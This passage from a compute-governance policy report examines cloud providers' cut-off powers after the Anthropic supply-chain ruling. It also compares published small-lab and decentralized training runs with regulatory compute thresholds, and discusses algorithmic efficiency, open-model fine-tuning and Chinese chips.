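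This ruling lets the department bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it, but does not stop a cloud company from renting chips to Anthropic. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries about how far the reasoning could go. It asks whether a cloud provider would become a supply-chain risk by warning that it will cut off a government customer that does not pay.

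Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed, because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. No decision is known.

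So government pressure through suppliers failed here, at least for computing power, but that offers little reassurance to a small lab. Judge Rita Lin (2026) delayed her March order by seven days, so nothing blocked the ban for its first 34 days. Amazon and Google had a financial stake in Anthropic and a reason to wait. A provider with no stake in a 15-person lab might have dropped it on the first day. Anthropic could also afford two lawsuits, and it had officials' posts as evidence.

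### Proposals for notice, reasons and appeal

Most proposals for fairer cut-offs come from the debate over social media. The Santa Clara Principles, written by civil-liberties groups and academics in 2018 and revised in 2021, ask companies to publish their rules, report how often they enforce them, explain each decision to the user affected, and let users appeal to someone who was not involved in the original decision. In 2022, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and dozens of allies argued that infrastructure companies should mostly avoid policing what their customers publish.

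If these ideas were applied to rented chips, a provider would publish what it checks and how much compute triggers a check, say which term a lab has broken, and let an outside reviewer decide disputes within days. The reviewer would need technical staff and a duty of confidentiality, because the lab might have to reveal its training plans, which a provider that competes with the lab should not see.

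The main objection to warning a customer is that it can move its models and data elsewhere before the provider cuts it off. Over a 10-gigabit connection, a lab could copy the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, to another cloud in under two minutes. Unit 8200 had seven weeks between the news reports and the cut-off to find somewhere else to store its data. Giving detailed reasons can also reveal how a provider detects misuse, or expose an informant.

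This is a good argument against requiring advance notice in an emergency, but a weaker one against requiring reasons and an appeal. A provider could freeze the job and the data first, explain why within two days and get a decision within ten. If the provider was wrong, a lab with 2,000 H100s would have lost about $2.2 million of computing time, which the provider could refund or make up with extra hours. That is a real cost to a small company, but much less than losing the whole run. If the provider's concern is an incomplete list of shareholders, acting suddenly has little benefit, so the provider could give the lab ordinary notice and a chance to supply the missing documents.

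The two Anthropic rulings show that the outcome of a case can depend on who decides what counts as an emergency. One court found nothing urgent enough to justify skipping a hearing, while the other accepted the government's explanation that it was preparing for war. A published list of emergencies, such as an active cyberattack or a stolen identity, would make it harder for providers to treat every doubt as urgent.

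A safe harbor for providers that serve properly checked customers, a protection banks lack, would also help, because US law currently protects refusing service more clearly than continuing it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services that act in good faith to restrict material they consider objectionable. Amazon raised Section 230 against Parler, but Public Citizen notes that the judge did not need to rule on it. It is doubtful that Section 230 covers stopping a training run, since the provision concerns access to material.

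Providers could also publish how many AI developers they refuse or suspend, broken down by customer size and reason. This would cost little, reveal little to attackers and show whether small labs fare worse than large ones. The figures would miss some refusals, though, because sales teams can turn customers away by not answering their emails.

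## How much small-lab training passes through a regulated provider

The rules and contract terms described so far work through a company that supplies chips to a developer. Nobody is known to have measured what share of small developers' training these rules and terms cover. However, several small developers have published the size of their models and training data, which is enough to compare their training runs with the threshold of 10^26 operations and the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. The comparison leaves out developers that keep these details private.

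### Published runs and the two thresholds

Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained Trinity Large with help from Prime Intellect, another start-up. According to Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, the model has 400 billion parameters and learned from 17 trillion tokens. It is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token, in this case 13 billion. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took

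6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion = 1.3 × 10^24 operations

That is 1.3% of 10^26, and would cost about $4.2 million at Nebius's rate.

Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started a larger run in September. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens of training data. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife donated the computing power through their foundation. The run needs about 2.5 × 10^24 operations and was due to finish on December 1, after 90 days.

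Other groups train over the internet, on chips spread across many places and owners. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was an early example, and Nous Research followed with Consilience. Covenant-72B is the largest such run known from 2026, and in *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) call it the largest to date. 0G Labs (2026) disputes this, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025. Its press release does not give the number of training tokens, so readers can't calculate the size of the run from it.

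| Run | Parameters and tokens | Chips | Operations | Aggregate TPP | Duty triggered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pluralis-8B (internet) | 8.6 billion, 500 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, over 40 days | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.6 million* | Neither |
| INTELLECT-1 (internet) | 10 billion, 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | 1.8 million | Neither |
| Consilience (internet) | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | 90 H100s for 90 days* | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1.5 million* | Neither |
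| Covenant-72B (internet) | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | About 160 B200s for 80 days* | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.8 million | Neither |
| INTELLECT-3 (one cluster) | 106 billion (12 billion active), further training only | 512 H200s for two months | At most 1.1 × 10^24* | 8.1 million | Neither |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion active), 17 trillion | 430 H100s for 90 days* | 1.3 × 10^24 | 6.8 million* | Neither, at this speed |
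| Marin | 535 billion (23 billion active), 18 trillion | 800 H100s for 90 days* | 2.5 × 10^24 | 12.7 million* | Possibly the TPP limit |

The starred figures are estimates. For Consilience, Trinity Large and Marin, they are the number of H100s needed to complete the training in 90 days at 40% utilization, not the chips the developers used.

Marin, the largest of these runs, reaches only 2.5% of 10^26 operations. The TPP limit is closer, but it applies only if the chips are outside the United States and serve companies from restricted countries. Marin's developers are American, so the limit would not affect them. A Chinese lab doing the same work in Malaysia would be just above the limit. If the lab took six months instead of three, it would need half as many chips and fall below the limit, as long as the data center had few other Chinese customers.

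Most of this training probably uses a cloud provider, because B200s and H200s are data-center chips that small groups usually rent, but the provider has no special duty toward these customers. A rule without a minimum size, like Commerce's proposed identity check for foreign customers, would cover many more of them. Most contributors to Pluralis-8B, however, used consumer GPUs over ordinary internet connections, with no cloud company involved.

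Even so, these runs have identifiable organizers. Pluralis Research ran a service that checked each machine before it could join, and it showed the run's progress on a public dashboard. A rule on developers could cover a company like this even though a rule on cloud companies could not.

### Why spreading a run costs efficiency

Chips that train a model together have to keep their copies of it synchronized. In the simplest method, each chip works through part of a batch of data, calculates how the model should change, and exchanges the result with all the others before the next batch. Machines in a data center exchange data at tens of gigabytes per second, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), which describes the Pluralis run. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits per second, hundreds of times slower.

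Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen with a model of 671 billion parameters and a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. One exchange, with 32 bits per parameter sent in each direction, takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Training would need about 235,000 of these exchanges, or roughly 5,000 years.

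Developers can exchange less data between sites by using a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. The copies diverge between exchanges, so the combined model learns less from the same amount of computation. Going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations to match the performance of one data center.

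The sites training Covenant-72B also compressed what they sent. Each shared only the largest 1.6% of its changes, rounded to two bits each, which cut traffic by a factor of more than 146. The sites computed for 20 minutes, then exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, the figure was about 82%.

These percentages measure only waiting time, not loss of quality. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in data centers on nearly twice as much data. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models were trained on different data. The result is good evidence that training over the internet works at this size, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, so comparable scores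 do not put such models close to the frontier.

Pluralis divided the model into seven parts so that a GPU with little memory could hold one. Its run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as H100s in a data center would have, so it would need about 1.6 times the computing power to match their speed.

### How large internet runs could become

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs distributed over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the computation used in the largest frontier runs. The computation used in these internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs was growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would match frontier runs in about five and a half years.

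If the compute used for training over the internet grew twentyfold a year, a run would pass the fixed threshold of 10^26 sooner, less than two years after Covenant-72B. But Covenant-72B, published in March 2026 and the largest known run of the year, falls within the range Epoch AI gave for earlier runs, so it does not show growth at that pace.

Whether the growth can continue depends mainly on how many chips volunteers and paid contributors will provide. Epoch AI made two comparisons:

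- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. An AI network of that size could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, a fifth of the threshold.
- The machines that run Bitcoin cost about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data center of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 operations, or 30 times the threshold.

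The threshold lies between the two figures, so they don't show whether internet runs will ever cross it. The Bitcoin figure is more speculative, because Bitcoin automatically pays the owners of its machines, and nobody has shown that contributors can earn comparable amounts by training a shared model. Epoch AI thinks internet runs are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

The starting point may also be lower than Epoch AI thought. It estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B ran at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 1/300 the speed of the largest data centers. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues published imply only about 7 × 10^16, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate.

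Large companies can also spread a run over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* treats this separately from community projects. The distinction matters for regulation because a large company owns or rents every site and connects them with fast private lines. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a run across a dozen sites that would use 10 gigawatts, but expects developers to build bigger single data centers first. A government could easily find a multi-site project that large. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* makes a similar point in its headline.

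### Less computing for the same capability

A fixed threshold also covers less over time because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Estimates of how fast this happens vary enormously. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range from 3 to 60 times less compute each year. The compute needed after some years is

compute needed = original compute ÷ (yearly factor)^years

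A model that needs 10^26 operations today would cost about $315 million to train at Nebius's rate. If the operations needed fall by a factor of 3 each year, the slow estimate, an equally capable model would need 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and cost $35 million. If they fall by a factor of 60 each year, the fast estimate, it would need 2.8 × 10^22, about as much as Pluralis-8B, and cost under $90,000. A project the size of Marin's could train an equally capable model a little over three years from now on the slow estimate, or 11 months from now on the fast one.

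The estimates differ so much partly because there is little data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a line only when at least three later models match an earlier frontier model with less training compute. Its data were too limited to show whether progress differs between small and large models. Matching an older model on benchmarks also does not prove that a new one could do the same harm.

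*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that restricting access to chips could slow progress in algorithms, since researchers need computing power to test new methods. It also accepts that better algorithms may limit what compute rules can achieve.

### Building on open models

A developer can skip most of the training by starting from a model whose weights someone else has published. SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) reports that developers often do this and that Prime Intellect runs a cloud platform designed for it.

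Prime Intellect's own example is INTELLECT-3, which it made by further training GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model from the Chinese lab Z.ai (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, *INTELLECT-3*, 2025). The company trained it on examples of reasoning and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the answers that score well. INTELLECT-3 scored 88% on a set of 2025 competition mathematics problems, against 82% for Z.ai's own finished version, and also beat that version on the five other tests in the report.

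The whole INTELLECT-3 project, including test runs, used at most about 1% of 10^26 operations. The true figure is probably well below that, because generating practice answers uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the compute that went into the original model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 1% of that compute would cost about $3 million at Nebius's rate. SB 1047 would have covered fine-tuning only above 3 × 10^25 operations, at least 28 times what INTELLECT-3 used.

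Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across machines connected over the internet, because they can generate practice answers without constantly exchanging data. More than 800 machines contributed answers to train INTELLECT-2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI. Generating the answers took four times as much computing as updating the model.

Capability can also increase without training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that letting a model reason for longer, or generate many answers and pick the best, can change how risky it is. Training thresholds do not count this computing.

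### Chips outside US control

A Chinese lab that trains on Huawei's chips in a Chinese data center doesn't need Nvidia or any of its sellers, so the checks on their customers don't apply to it. Until recently, few labs could train large models this way. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, June 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in running AI models but were struggling with the much more complex job of training them.

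A partial success prompted that report. By the Shenzhen government's own account, a cluster of about 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips had further trained all 1.6 trillion parameters of a DeepSeek model (James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Further training takes far less computing than training a model from scratch.

The Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek plans to train its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the newer Ascend 950 as the main training chip and gives 2027 as the date. A Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, published shortly after the November rule, says DeepSeek has already been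 training V5 on Ascend chips. Both could be true if early work has begun on older chips. DeepSeek has not confirmed either account.

If V5 succeeds, it will show that a leading Chinese lab can train a frontier model without American chips, but not that smaller labs can, because Huawei cannot make enough chips. The Hindustan Times article puts Huawei's planned 2026 production of its latest chip at around 750,000, far short of demand. A huge data center in Inner Mongolia that holds many of these chips has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. A small lab would have to compete with DeepSeek and the big internet companies for a limited supply.

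The November rule may also push Chinese companies toward Huawei sooner. Jensen Huang and other critics of export controls argue that the United States has more influence if China depends on American technology. Supporters answer that China's government had already decided to build its own chip industry. The evidence so far fits both arguments, since DeepSeek's plan became public about two weeks before the rule came out.

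### What still needs a large provider

Frontier developers' training runs are moving further above the 10^26 threshold. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be 25 times bigger in two years, so a lab that wants to keep up will need a cluster too large for any provider to overlook. Reflection already rents computing power on this scale.

Barnett notes that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI computing power. But the remainder is not negligible. Epoch AI put the world's total at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even 1% of that would be equivalent to 157,000 H100s, nearly five times as many as a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations requires.

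Serving a model to many users also takes a lot of computing power, which is a problem for the Chinese labs. According to the Hindustan Times article, DeepSeek has since mid-November limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, to free up chips for training. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers soon after it released Kimi K3 in July, and apologized in October for limiting usage. Engineers at both companies and at Alibaba said that chip shortages had repeatedly slowed their research.

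A provider could therefore notice a small lab when its product becomes popular, even if the lab trained the model cheaply. This helps against risks from wide use, but it does little about a small group that wants to misuse a model privately, because a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few chips.

### What researchers would put in place of fixed thresholds

None of these researchers gives a date by which thresholds will stop working. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favors halting frontier development, thinks it may be impossible to know in advance when they will. He expects compute rules to become unworkable eventually if algorithms keep improving, for example once a single consumer GPU can train a dangerous model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds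 "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

One response is to keep the threshold but update it quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points to the European Union, where the Commission can update the AI Act's compute threshold without going back to the full Parliament. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring. If the computing power needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. Governments would therefore have to monitor more computing power over time, or monitor a great deal from the start.

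Barnett proposes more far-reaching controls. Governments would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centers, track newly made chips, and restrict research that makes training more efficient or easier to spread out. They could also limit the memory in unmonitored clusters, making it harder to train large models across many small ones. He wants governments to prepare now, while chips are still concentrated, even if they never decide to stop anyone.

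These proposals would cover additional training, much of it by small developers. If a regulator divided the 10^26 threshold by 3 every year to keep pace with the slow estimate, the threshold would fall to the level of the Montreal lab's 2,000-chip run in about two and a half years and to that of a project like Marin in a little over three. At the fast estimate, both would be above the threshold within a year. Barnett's proposed research restrictions could affect small labs sooner, because Prime Intellect, Pluralis and Covenant AI all work on the methods he wants governments to restrict.
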